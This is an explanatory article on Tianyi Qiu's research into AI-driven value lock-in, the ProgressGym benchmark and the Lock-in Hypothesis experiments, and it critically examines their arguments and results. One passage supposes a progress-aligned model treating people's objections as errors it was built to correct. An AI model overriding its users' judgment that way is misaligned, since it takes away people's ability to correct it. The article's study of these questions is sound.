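# Tianyi Qiu on moral progress and AI-driven value lock-in

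## Who Tianyi Qiu is, and the argument for progress alignment

Tianyi (Alex) Qiu is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Qiu is particularly concerned with how human values change. Many Europeans and Americans of 1700 accepted slavery, and an AI system that reflected their preferences would have defended it. If such systems had also been that society's tutors, clerks and confidants, abolition might have come later or never. Qiu argues that AI trained on today's preferences could preserve current moral mistakes in the same way.

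Value lock-in occurs when one set of values or beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change, while alternatives fade. Moral progress is improvement in a society's moral beliefs and practices. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the abolition of slavery as an example and holds that moral progress has historically counteracted lock-in. Progress alignment is Qiu's name for alignment methods that learn how human values change and carry that change forward.

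### Career and the alignment survey

Qiu studied computer science at Peking University, where he was a member of the PKU-Alignment Team. In 2024, while finishing his undergraduate degree, he worked as a research intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. *ProgressGym*, a benchmark built from nine centuries of text, appeared that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Qiu led the project, and Yang Zhang contributed equally to the technical work.

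The Foresight Institute's undated biography, *Tianyi Alex Qiu*, describes him as an Anthropic AI Safety Fellow in London. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started the fellowship as a pilot with six months of funding and mentorship for safety research, so Qiu may no longer hold that post in late 2026. The institute credits him with leading research that won best-paper awards at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference, and at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on pluralistic alignment. ML Anthology's author index entry, *Qiu, Tianyi Alex*, lists two papers he co-wrote for the ICLR 2026 conference, one on truthfulness under weak supervision and one on auditing language models.

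Before ProgressGym, Qiu co-led the writing of a long review of the alignment field, according to his profile page, Manifund's *Tianyi (Alex) Qiu*. He is listed second among the review's two dozen authors. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) name four objectives for an aligned system: robustness (it behaves well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability (people can understand how it reaches its outputs), controllability (people can direct and correct it) and ethicality (it respects human norms and values). They divide the research into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment is training meant to make a system aligned, including learning from feedback and coping with situations unlike the training data. Backward alignment is checking whether the training succeeded and governing the system accordingly. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published the review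 in 2025 as *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*.

Ethicality is the objective that changing values affect, since a system that respects one decade's norms may violate the next decade's. Qiu and his ProgressGym co-authors later cited the review to support their claim that developers could build an imitation of moral progress into the alignment procedure.

### How preference training works

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions well. Developers improve its answers through preference training, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then use many of these judgments to adjust the model.

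In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, the reward model estimates the chance that a person prefers a to b as σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for differing greatly from the model they started with.

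Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of answers but no reward model. It scores an answer as β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)), where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model at the start of training, and β is a constant that controls how far the two may diverge. Substituting this score into the formula for the human choice gives a training objective that raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Qiu and colleagues note that the two methods have the same optimum in theory, if one ignores the biases that a reward model's design and starting point introduce.

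Both methods aim at agreement with choices that certain people made at a certain time, and this shared feature is what matters for Qiu's purposes. If those people share a moral blind spot, their mistake enters the data as a correct label, and neither formula distinguishes it from the other labels.

### The argument

Qiu put the case in two places in 2024: the introduction to ProgressGym, and a funding proposal, Qiu's *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*. Laid out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

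1. Present-day moral beliefs contain serious errors that nobody has yet identified.
2. Language models learn those beliefs from their training data and repeat them to users.
3. What the models repeat affects what users believe.
4. Retraining the models on users' latest preferences does not break the cycle, because the models have already shaped those preferences.
5. So the errors could, by default, become permanent.

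The claim about hidden errors is an induction from history. Earlier societies were confident and badly wrong, and it would be odd if the present one were the exception. ProgressGym cites the philosopher Evan Williams, who argued in 2015 that an unnoticed moral catastrophe is probably going on now, and the funding proposal adds that people are still fundamentally confused about consciousness. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad conclude from the same history that aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent ..." They also argue that natural selection shaped some human values, and may have done so in a way that gives people reason to distrust those values.

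*ProgressGym* cites two kinds of evidence that models influence users: the roles language models already fill, as assistants, romantic partners, authors and schoolteachers, and a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. The argument doesn't require models to really have values. The project's talk slides, PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym*, describe whether they do as debatable and claim only that models trained differently behave in ways people associate with different values. Still, the experiment is weak evidence for a claim about whole societies, because a model that pushes one side of a question is unlike a chatbot that reflects average opinion, and a shift after one writing session may fade.

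Qiu's argument depends most on the step about retraining, because the obvious reply is that developers can update their models whenever opinion moves. A simple calculation, which is not Qiu's, shows how AI could still slow moral change. Suppose a society's view of some question is a point on a line, and without AI it would move a distance d each decade. Developers retrain the model every decade to match the current view exactly. People's next view is a weighted average, with weight w on the model's output and weight 1 − w on the view they would have reached by themselves. Since the model repeats the current view, society moves only (1 − w)d each decade. If w is one half, moral change happens at half the speed. It stops only if w is 1, which means people take their views entirely from the model.

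So Qiu is right that moral change still slows even with constant retraining. But this shows only a delay, and his conclusion is about permanence. To support that conclusion, the argument needs a further mechanism, such as d itself shrinking as the dissenters who start moral change disappear. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), a later paper Qiu co-wrote, defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and models one such mechanism, a threshold of mutual trust between people and AI beyond which beliefs settle on something false.

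Permanence matters so much because Qiu classes the outcome as an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally defined that term to cover human extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Qiu argues that a permanent and premature lock-in would qualify because it would forfeit most of humanity's future utility and perpetuate present suffering, making it about as bad as extinction and potentially worse. This follows if the lock-in is permanent and if better values would have made the future enormously better. In the proposal, Qiu asserts the second condition more than argues for it, though the remark about consciousness suggests an argument that might support it. If some kinds of mind matter and people never find out, the loss grows with the number of such minds.

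### The 2024 proposal

The proposal appeared on Manifund, a website where researchers seek money for projects. Qiu called lock-in urgent because it could happen with existing language models, before any AI was powerful enough to transform the economy. He considered this true of only a few existential risks from AI, including help for bioterrorists. He also called lock-in extremely neglected, and in 2024 counted fewer than three people in the AI safety community working on it full-time, including himself. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address the theme, though many are theoretical or commentary.

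Qiu was more careful about tractability. The proposal concedes that a full account of moral progress is probably out of reach, but argues that an imperfect method only has to do better than lock-in. Qiu took some hope from the use of language models in psychotherapy and in talking conspiracy theorists out of their beliefs, which he read as signs that models can support deep reflection. But in both cases the person in charge of the conversation already knows what would count as improvement, so correcting unknown moral errors is harder.

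The proposal lists three routes. One is lifelong alignment, meaning algorithms that keep updating a model's values as human values change, which ProgressGym had begun to explore. Another uses AI reasoning, either to work on moral philosophy directly or to help people think harder about their own views through Socratic questioning. The most ambitious is a new alignment framework that would converge on perfect moral progress given enough computing power. Learning from historical data can extend a trend, but Qiu and colleagues admit that it is much less clear how it could produce a new moral concept, and new concepts seem to have driven much of the progress in the past. They suggest AI-assisted moral philosophy as a possible remedy.

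Qiu's funding requests ranged from $10,000 for computing to as much as $50,000 each for contests and for experiments on whether talking with AI can help people make moral progress. He named two likely causes of failure: choosing the wrong technical path, or building something that works but that the leading AI companies ignore. The proposal raised no money, but Qiu had written that the research would continue with or without it.

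### Who decides what counts as progress

ProgressGym argues that nobody has to decide the direction of progress, because an algorithm can infer it from the historical record. Qiu and colleagues describe this approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about that direction, and present the neutrality partly as a guard against misuse.

That may be neutral between political camps, but it favors later values over earlier ones, because two of the three tasks in ProgressGym score a method by how close it brings values to those of later centuries. If the next century turned cruel, a method that predicted the cruelty would score well. The historical record is also mostly in English and reflects how values changed in a few societies. The team acknowledged the problem in its talk slides, adding "but what exactly?" in brackets after defining the reward as "some measure of moral progress."

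Moral trends can also reverse over shorter periods. The paper *value forecasting* examines one such reversal, concentrated among Republicans and young adults, and interprets it as a sign of backlash. Forecasting values would then require predicting when progress will provoke resistance. The data cannot determine whether a progress-aligned model should follow the backlash or treat it as a detour, because that depends on whether the original trend or its reversal was the improvement.

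The same problem arises with individuals. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preferences an AI should follow when a person's moral choices differ from one occasion to another. Someone might give a scarce kidney to the younger patient in March and to the sicker one in June, either because they changed their mind for good reasons or because they made a mistake. The paper concludes that the right response depends on which it was, and that methods based on people's choices are poorly suited to finding out how and why people change. These methods include RLHF and DPO, which ProgressGym's version of progress alignment builds on.

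Some critics agree with Qiu that locking in current values is a problem, but reject any solution that, like Qiu's, uses the trend of moral change as a guide. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) warns that any fixed choice of morality "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal". But the paper regards morality as a coordination device, comparable to an operating system, and holds that different conditions select for different forms of it. On that view values adapt without improving, so there is no progress for a model to learn. A blog post, *What do we want AI to align to?* (2025), likewise argues that alignment to one universal value system could halt civilisation's progress, but it also calls alignment with humanity's long-term future nearly impossible.

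### Whether the argument needs moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Talk of progress seems to presuppose it, since improvement has to be towards something, and a framework that converges on "perfect" moral progress seems to need a fixed destination. The online essay *notes on the possibility of moral progress* argues optimistically that philosophy has advanced and can advance further. Most modern concepts in moral philosophy date from the 1700s or later, and two thirds of the notable thought experiments on Wikipedia's list come from after 1900. This history shows that philosophers have more tools than they used to, but not that they are closer to moral truth, so an anti-realist can accept it too.

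*Bounded Morality* (2026) defines progress without assuming a uniquely correct morality. Progress means doing better by a fixed moral objective with fixed resources, and in the longer term it means cultural or technological change that extends what moral reasoning can achieve. This definition is coherent, and an engineer could use it, but someone still has to choose the objective. The dispute over slavery was about whose interests that objective should include.

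*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI could acquire moral values even if moral realism is false, by a process like convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. At most, this explains how AI might come to share human values, and it gives no reason to think AI would improve on them.

Qiu takes no position on moral realism in the proposal, and part of the argument holds even if realism is false. People who think moral claims only express considered attitudes may still want to be able to reconsider those attitudes, and lock-in would take that ability away. The comparison with extinction is harder to defend without realism. It requires a standard by which revised values would be vastly better than present ones, and the only standards available would be the attitudes of some group, present or future.

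### Whether moving values forward is more dangerous than following them

A great merit of a model that follows people's present wishes is that its behavior changes when they change their minds. If a model instead used its own estimate of moral progress, it might treat their objections as errors it was built to correct.

The calculation about the brake changes if developers train the model to repeat society's predicted next view instead of its current one. If the prediction is right, society moves the full distance d and the brake is gone. This is the advantage Qiu and colleagues claim for training on forecasts of what people would have come to value without the model. But if the developers predict a movement e when the true one would have been d, society moves (1 − w)d + we. Lock-in is a serious worry only when w is large, and the developers' forecast then almost entirely determines where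 society goes, so a mistake in progress alignment does the most damage under the same conditions that make it worth having.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a subtler danger, using a theoretical model of AI that limits what its own user can do. Because the limits are credible, other people can trust the user, and those willing to cooperate when others do begin to cooperate. But the same commitment gives selfish people a material advantage, so the share of willing cooperators falls over time, and in mixed populations the use of moral AI eventually drops to zero. The outcome can be better if people can refuse to deal with each other. The paper is about cooperation and has no account of moral progress, but it undercuts the assumption that better conduct by machines leads to better values in people, since that conduct could displace those values instead.

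But following present wishes is also a moral choice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never specify everything they value, so any objective written into a powerful system leaves out things that later generations will think important. Its example is an AI of 2026 that gives too little weight to digital sentience or the welfare of the far future. By 2050 people see the omission, but the systems are too entrenched to modify. This is a hypothetical scenario, and the paper doesn't measure how entrenched such systems would be. If it is even roughly right, though, a model that is supposed to change with its users will fail to do so when they need it to.

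Qiu replies to the worry about error that an imperfect method can still be better than the alternative, which he takes to be lock-in. ProgressGym also acknowledges the risk of optimising too hard for a single flawed metric of progress, suggests combining several, and says that technical methods need social and governance measures alongside them. But the comparison with lock-in is too narrow, because people could also reduce w by relying less on AI for their opinions or by using many models that disagree, and then nobody would have to forecast the right direction. The Socratic route in Qiu's proposal has some of the same advantage, because a model that asks questions leaves the conclusion to the person answering. His Foresight Institute biography now lists human truth-seeking alongside moral progress as the aim of his work.

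## ProgressGym, a benchmark built from nine centuries of text

Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym to test alignment methods on past changes in moral views, since nobody can test them against the views of 2200. They trained language models on the writing of each century since the thirteenth and use each model to stand in for the people of its time. They test whether an AI that learns from the earlier centuries can keep up with the later ones or anticipate them. In their talk slides, they compare the project to OpenAI Gym, a set of simulated environments that gave reinforcement learning researchers common problems to work on.

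### The texts and the models

The corpus contains 38 GB of text dated from 1221 to 2022. It comes from four public collections: the Internet Archive, Project Gutenberg, Early English Books Online, and Pile of Law, which contains legal and administrative documents. Pile of Law supplies 1.75 million of the 1.83 million documents and, based on average document lengths, more than two thirds of the characters. The corpus is therefore largely writing by lawyers and officials.

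Old books scan badly, so the team first ran scripts that removed about 15% of the characters, mostly stray symbols and library notices. It then used Mistral-7B, a small modern language model, to correct scanning errors and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. This made the texts usable, but it also means a modern model rewrote some medieval texts before the team trained the historical models on them.

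To check that the corpus reflects real change, the team scored it on five themes, including religion and democracy. The religion score peaks in the sixteenth century, the time of the Reformation, and drops sharply after the seventeenth. The scoring is rough, and for individual texts from the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries, the religion score is less accurate than a constant guess. The century averages could still be about right.

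For each of the nine centuries, Qiu and colleagues continued training two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on that century's texts. They then trained the models to answer questions, using about 3,000 exchanges that GPT-4 had judged timeless and free of moral opinion. They released the data and all 18 models, or 36 counting the versions from before and after the question-answering stage separately.

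The human proxy models stand in for the people of each century. They also retain knowledge from outside their century, because Llama 3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of modern text. Asked how God relates to the King, the thirteenth-century model calls God the ultimate ruler, while the twenty-first-century model answers that it depends on the culture. But the thirteenth-century model also writes that "in many monarchies" people consider the King to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject.

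### Measuring a model's values

Nobody can read a model's moral views from its billions of parameters, so the team gives each model a questionnaire. The team started with 1,868 questions from existing research on moral dilemmas, moral foundations and worldviews, and expanded the set to 5,104 by rephrasing questions and generating new scenarios. One question is whether a student who missed an assignment should accept the consequences or invent a family tragedy.

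The answers yield 19 scores:

- five for basic rules, such as not killing or causing pain
- five for social rules, such as keeping promises and obeying the law
- five for the weight a model gives to care, loyalty, fairness, authority and purity
- four for its leaning towards traditional, modern, postmodern or "integrated" worldviews

Each score reflects how likely the model is to give a certain kind of answer, averaged over different wordings of the question.

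To compare two models, the team treats each list of 19 scores as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The result is 1 when the scores are in identical proportions. Even quite different models can have a high similarity, because probabilities are never negative and so the arrows all point in broadly the same direction. For example, if one model follows one rule 90% of the time and another rule 50% of the time, and a second model does the reverse, their similarity on those two scores alone is still 0.85.

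### The formal setting

Qiu and colleagues describe progress alignment as a partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, an agent acts repeatedly, and the chance of each next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot see the state directly and has to infer it, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms.

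The hidden state is what people value, which ProgressGym represents by the parameters of the human proxy model. An action is a question or request that the AI puts to the proxy, and the observation is the proxy's reply. Utility measures how well the whole sequence went, and each task defines it differently. Each step lasts a century, so there are at most nine steps.

The slides describe the action a little differently, as the AI's choice of its own values. The two descriptions are compatible if the AI's values determine what it says. In the experiments, the conversation is much narrower than the formalism allows. The proxy answers a fixed, two-choice moral questionnaire, and its answers become the preference data for training the AI.

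### The three tasks

PG-Follow tests whether an AI can keep up with changing human values. At each step, the AI trains on the preferences of the current century's proxy and is scored on its similarity to that proxy, for a maximum total of 8. Qiu and colleagues regard this as only a prerequisite, since a model that merely follows still tends to reinforce the status quo.

PG-Predict uses the same stream of preferences but rewards similarity to later centuries. For each century on the timeline, the scoring rule takes the AI's highest similarity to that century or any later one, and adds these up. Suppose the timeline had three centuries and an AI's similarities to them, in order, were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The highest value from each century onward is 0.9, so the AI scores 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. If the similarities were in the opposite order, it would score 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2. Qiu and colleagues give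 45 as a perfect score for the whole task.

PG-Coevolve adds the AI's influence on people. At each step, the team trains the AI on human preferences. The team then trains a simulated human, first on answers from the next century's proxy, to represent ordinary moral change, and then on the AI's answers. The score, again out of 45, applies PG-Predict's rule to the simulated human, so an AI does well if that human ends up close to later centuries.

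The balance between those two rounds of training corresponds to w, the weight that people give to AI, in the earlier calculation about slowed moral change. Qiu and colleagues chose the simplest simulation they could and did not estimate the balance from real people. The task's formal definition also differs from its pseudocode. In the definition, the AI observes the simulated human, whose views it has already influenced, but in the pseudocode it learns at every step from the original historical proxy, which it has never influenced. If the pseudocode is accurate, PG-Coevolve omits the half of the feedback loop that makes constant retraining inadequate in Qiu's argument.

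### Lifelong and extrapolative algorithms

Lifelong algorithms repeat RLHF or DPO every century. The iterative version continues from the model trained in the previous century, while the independent version starts from the original model each time. Extrapolative algorithms use the same training methods but first replace the present century's preference data with a forecast.

The forecast works on one question at a time. Suppose the proxy chooses between answers A and B, and the label is +1 if it prefers A and −1 if it prefers B. If the label is −1 in one century and +1 in the next, first-order extrapolation draws a straight line through the two points. The forecast is then +3 for the following century and +5 for the one after that. A larger absolute value means a stronger preference. To train on a label of +3, the team puts three copies of the comparison into the data, with a limit of five.

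First order means a straight line through the latest two observations, and second order means a parabola through the latest three. This reading follows from an appendix theorem, in which the team fits a polynomial of degree M through the latest M + 1 observations, and it matches their equating of lifelong training with order zero elsewhere. The paper's main text, read literally, gives a different result. It requires the difference of order M between successive observations to be zero, which for M = 1 would mean no change, so the forecast would repeat the last label, +1.

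The team tested first-order forecasts one century ahead and second-order forecasts two centuries ahead. If the last three labels are a, b and c, with c the latest, the second-order forecast is 3a − 8b + 6c. Small changes in the labels shift it sharply. Labels of −1, −1 and +1 give +11, which the limit cuts to five copies.

The parabola gives a stranger forecast when a change of view has settled. Suppose the proxies for the eighteenth, nineteenth and twentieth centuries had labels of −1, +1 and +1 on a question about slavery, where +1 means condemning it. The forecast for the twenty-second century would be 3(−1) − 8(1) + 6(1) = −5, a strong preference for defending slavery, because the parabola extends the slowing change into a reversal. A straight line through the last two points would correctly keep the label at +1.

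### What the experiments found

The team ran the benchmark in 2024 on only the 8-billion-parameter models, for lack of computing resources. PKU-Alignment's *Quickstart* documentation also uses that size by default. The table gives the scores Qiu and colleagues report. Higher scores are better. "Failed" means training broke the model's ability to follow instructions, and a dash marks a combination the team skipped.

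| Task and training | Lifelong, iterative | Lifelong, independent | First-order, iterative | First-order, independent | Second-order, iterative | Second-order, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow, RLHF | 3.579 | 4.275 | 0.584 | 6.238 | 2.550 | 6.753 |
| Follow, DPO | 7.034 | 6.913 | 6.947 | 6.784 | 6.678 | 6.624 |
| Predict, RLHF | 23.251 | 16.841 | 5.088 | 27.156 | 18.071 | 29.489 |
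| Predict, DPO | 31.683 | 31.336 | 31.328 | 30.997 | 30.073 | 29.807 |
| Coevolve, RLHF | – | 38.645 | – | failed | – | failed |
| Coevolve, DPO | – | 36.650 | – | 36.538 | – | 38.959 |

DPO beats RLHF in 13 of the 15 direct comparisons, though two of those wins came only because the RLHF run failed. The team suspects that biases in RLHF's reward model are to blame. On PG-Predict, even the worst DPO score is higher than the best RLHF score, so the training method mattered more than whether the algorithm forecast anything.

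Under DPO, forecasting lowered scores on PG-Predict, the task designed to reward it. Lifelong training, which makes no forecast, came first with 31.683, and both second-order versions came last. First-order extrapolation did not come first in any row, and it produced the two lowest scores on PG-Follow and PG-Predict, although under DPO it usually ranked in the middle. Qiu and colleagues take its poor results as a hint that moral progress is too complicated for a simple trend line.

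The evidence for that is weak because many of the RLHF scores mainly reflect model breakdowns. On PG-Follow and PG-Predict, a round counts as zero if the model can no longer answer sensibly. A total of 0.584 out of 8 is less than a working model would usually earn in a single century, so most of the rounds probably failed. The team attributes the good RLHF results of second-order extrapolation to stability. A method can outscore others by preventing a small model from breaking down, even if it predicts nothing, and stronger models might not break down in the same way.

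The best result for extrapolation is on PG-Coevolve, the task closest to Qiu's worry about lock-in. With DPO, the second-order version scored 38.959 and lifelong training scored 36.650. But lifelong training, which uses no forecast, reached 38.645 with RLHF, and the table gives only one figure for each combination, without error ranges. The team calls the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

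### Whether the benchmark measures moral progress

Since the human proxies supply both the training data and the correct answers, the benchmark depends on how well they represent their centuries. Qiu and colleagues compared the proxies and found that their worldviews mostly differ more the further apart their centuries are. But all nine are very similar on moral foundations such as care and loyalty. The team suggests that basic morality has been stable throughout history. The similarity may also be because the extra training barely changed what Llama 3 had already learned. The team concedes that the proxies have limited ability to reflect historical trends, and it later trained a second set to capture those trends better.

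The scores suggest the same weakness. Under DPO, every method's PG-Predict score is between 4.50 and 4.57 times its PG-Follow score. If the centuries differed much in their measured values, an AI that stayed close to the present would sometimes do badly at resembling the future, and scores on the two tasks would not track each other so closely. The results also omit a model with no alignment training, so it is impossible to tell how much of a score of 7 out of 8 is due to the training.

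PG-Predict has another problem that better proxies would not solve. The AI under test is also a version of Llama 3, so it starts with some knowledge of how values later changed. An AI that ignored the thirteenth century's preferences and gave twenty-first-century answers would score well, because the rule never penalizes it for being too far ahead. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that an AI can forecast the next century's values, which are not in any model's training data. There is also only one human history to test on. The team's roadmap suggests adding realistic synthetic histories, but those would need a theory of how values change, which the benchmark is supposed to help find.

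English accounts for 99.94% of the documents in the corpus, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection does not represent most human cultures. They also warn that the mix of sources changes over time, so an apparent change in values may only be a change in the kind of document that survives. They posted a summary on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where an anonymous commenter objected that what people write about morality is not what they do. The comment is mostly abuse, but this point is a good one, since a century of sermons against greed, for example, would be poor evidence that people were generous.

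The team does not use the appendices to answer the earlier objection to its claim of neutrality, that PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve reward later values even if they are worse. In the ethics statement, it only restates the claim and promises to condemn misuse and support whistleblowing. The team's best defense is that the software lets other researchers write new tasks with their own definition of utility. This makes the framework neutral, but not the two tasks, and anyone who writes a replacement will have to decide what counts as improvement.

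### Use since 2024

NeurIPS gave the paper a spotlight, a distinction for a minority of accepted papers, and the team invited others to submit algorithms and tasks to a public leaderboard. Qiu requested money on Manifund for the computing needed to develop the leaderboard and related infrastructure and run them for a month. The page for PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym-LeaderBoard* has at some point shown a runtime error in place of the rankings. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 22 stars and three copies by other developers for the code, which had last been changed that March. These numbers are modest for a project meant to do for progress alignment what OpenAI Gym did for reinforcement learning, though they exclude people who used only the data or models.

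## The lock-in hypothesis and its three tests

PG-Coevolve seems to leave out half of the feedback loop between people and AI. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, presented in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICML, Qiu, Zhonghao He, Tejasveer Chugh and Max Kleiman-Weiner study the whole loop, in which models also learn from people they have influenced. They hypothesize that this loop entrenches what people already believe, so that the diversity of ideas falls first and false beliefs may then become permanent.

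The team looks for the mechanism that Qiu's 2024 argument lacked, first in a mathematical model, then in a simulation, and finally in records of real ChatGPT conversations.

### How an echo can outweigh evidence

In the mathematical model, agents estimate an unknown number μ. Every round, each agent makes a noisy observation of μ. Each agent keeps a private estimate, which is the average of its own observations, and a combined estimate, which also includes what other agents reported in the previous round. Each estimate has a precision, a measure of confidence that should grow in proportion to the number of observations behind it.

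A trust matrix W sets how much the agents take from each other. The entry in row i and column j is the share of agent j's precision that agent i adds to its own. If p is the agents' private precision and q their combined precision, then

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + Wq(t).

The combined estimate is the average of the private estimate and the others' reports, weighted by these precisions.

The mistake is in the last term, where agents treat every report as new, independent evidence even though it partly repeats what they said earlier. Suppose Ann tells Bob that the answer is about 10, and Bob, having no better idea, repeats it. Ann takes this as confirmation, becomes surer, and tells Bob so. The precision from private observations grows by the same amount each round, but the echoed part is multiplied by a factor. If that factor is greater than 1, the echoed part eventually outweighs any new evidence.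 The earliest observations have been repeated most often, so their errors count the most, and later evidence hardly counts.

The multiplier is the spectral radius of W, the size of its largest eigenvalue. The team calculates it for one language model and N − 1 users who talk only to the model. If λ₁ is the model's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the model, the spectral radius is the square root of (N−1)λ₁λ₂. The threshold is therefore (N−1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

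In a group of 100 users and one model, with the same trust in both directions, a trust of 0.05 gives a product of 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. An echo then shrinks to a quarter of its weight on each trip from users to model and back, and the group finds the truth. At a trust of 0.1 the product is 1, and users become more confident than their evidence justifies but still reach the truth. At 0.2 the product is 4, so the echo quadruples on each trip. In the long run, an observation has about a quarter of the weight of one made two rounds earlier, and the group ends up certain of something false.

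As printed, the theorem is about the wrong estimate. According to it, the private estimate has zero probability of converging to μ, but that estimate is an average of an agent's own observations, so it approaches μ however much the agents trust each other. The proof in Appendix B defines the error using the combined estimate, which is evidently the one that fails to converge.

The theorem also shows only that the group's belief won't settle exactly on μ, not how far off it will be. With 100 users, a trust of 0.2 and independent observations, the update rule gives a typical final error of less than a tenth of the noise in one observation, because the first rounds already pool a hundred people's evidence. A large error requires early evidence that misleads everyone in the same direction. A shared moral blind spot might mislead people this way, and in this model better evidence would then come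 too late to correct the error.

All of this depends on users failing to notice the echo. Users who knew that the model's answers partly repeated their own opinions could trust those answers less. In the last example, reducing users' trust in the model from 0.2 to 0.05 brings the product back to 1. Users who could subtract the echo exactly would count each observation once and find the truth in a group of any size.

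A huge number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in either. With a million users, a trust of just over 0.001 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold, but a model that averages its users gives each of them less weight as their number grows. If λ₁ is 1/(N−1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires users to weight the model's report at more than its full stated precision. The team similarly observes in a footnote that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends.

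The appendix extends the theorem to cases where trust differs between users and changes slowly. The proof assumes that the matrix is primitive, meaning that its powers eventually contain no zeros. This assumption fails for a network in which everyone talks only to a central model. Treating two rounds as a single step would probably fix the proof.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a related conclusion with a model that involves no double counting of confidence. People receive evidence once, at the start, then repeatedly average the opinions of people they listen to with the output of an AI trained on the population's opinions. Learning is measured by how close the final consensus comes to the average of the original evidence. If the AI updates slowly enough, developers can weight the training data in ways that improve learning across a broad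 range of possible societies. If it updates too quickly, no range of weights does so, because the AI keeps relearning opinions it has just shaped.

This counts against the argument that developers can prevent lock-in by retraining often. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that local AIs, each trained on one community or topic, improve learning in every environment they consider. Replacing them with a single global AI worsens learning on at least one topic. These findings support using many different models as a remedy for lock-in.

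### One hundred simulated users

The simulation replaces the equations with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play the users, and one more model plays an authority they consult. The team took four debates from the Reddit forum Change My View. They are about whether public discourse has become stupider since Trump's election in 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court.

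In each round, the authority sees opinions from the group and picks the one that best represents its own view. The users hear its choice and update their opinions. GPT-4.1 places every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme statements. After 200 rounds, the group had converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and the team found the same pattern across eight runs. In the Ginsburg debate, the opinions started in two camps, with an average close to 0.5, and ended clustered tightly around 0.9, on the side that defends her decision.

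No new evidence enters during those 200 rounds, so the simulation can't test the theorem's claim that an echo can outweigh a steady supply of good evidence. Any group whose members keep moving towards a common summary of their opinions will tend to converge, whether the summary comes from a language model or a person. The team acknowledges this gap and wants later simulations to include new empirical evidence.

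The prompts also encourage convergence on an extreme position and may account for a good deal of it. They tell users that the authority has expertise and, in the published examples, that the users have elevated trust in it. They forbid users to answer that "it's a complex issue" and require an unambiguous stance. The authority can only choose from existing opinions.

The team also reported an earlier design that failed. Simulated users consulted a tutor and edited a shared list of 100 statements, which initially contained moral claims on subjects such as euthanasia and capital punishment. Statements about research integrity came to fill the whole list in one of three runs, and statements about the thalamus, a part of the brain, filled it in another. This stopped happening when the team removed the rule that cut the list back to 100 items, so they concluded that the rule was the main cause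 and dropped the design.

### What ChatGPT users talked about

To study real behavior, the team used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users of a free website that gave access to ChatGPT. The team removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest, and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis uses the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

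Lineage diversity measures how widely a set of concepts is spread over the tree. For every pair of concepts, take the smallest branch that contains both and divide the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch. Then average these ratios over all pairs. In a tree of size n, the score is

1 − log(average ratio) / log n.

Suppose the tree has 100 concepts. "Abortion" and "euthanasia" might share a branch of 10, which gives a ratio of 10 and a score of 0.5. "Abortion" and "tariffs" might share only the whole tree, which gives a ratio of 1 and a score of 1. Identical concepts score 0. If half the pairs are like the first and half like the second, the average ratio is 5.5 and the score is about 0.63.

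This score measures the diversity of topics, not of opinions. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate can use the same concepts, and a society could discuss fewer subjects while disagreeing about them as much as ever. The team treats falling diversity as an early sign of lock-in. It may be, but the score could also fall because people have learned what a chatbot is useful for.

The overall trends are mixed. Between 2023 and 2024, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The diversity of all concepts together fell with both models. The team suggests users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but doubts that this explains the difference on value-laden topics.

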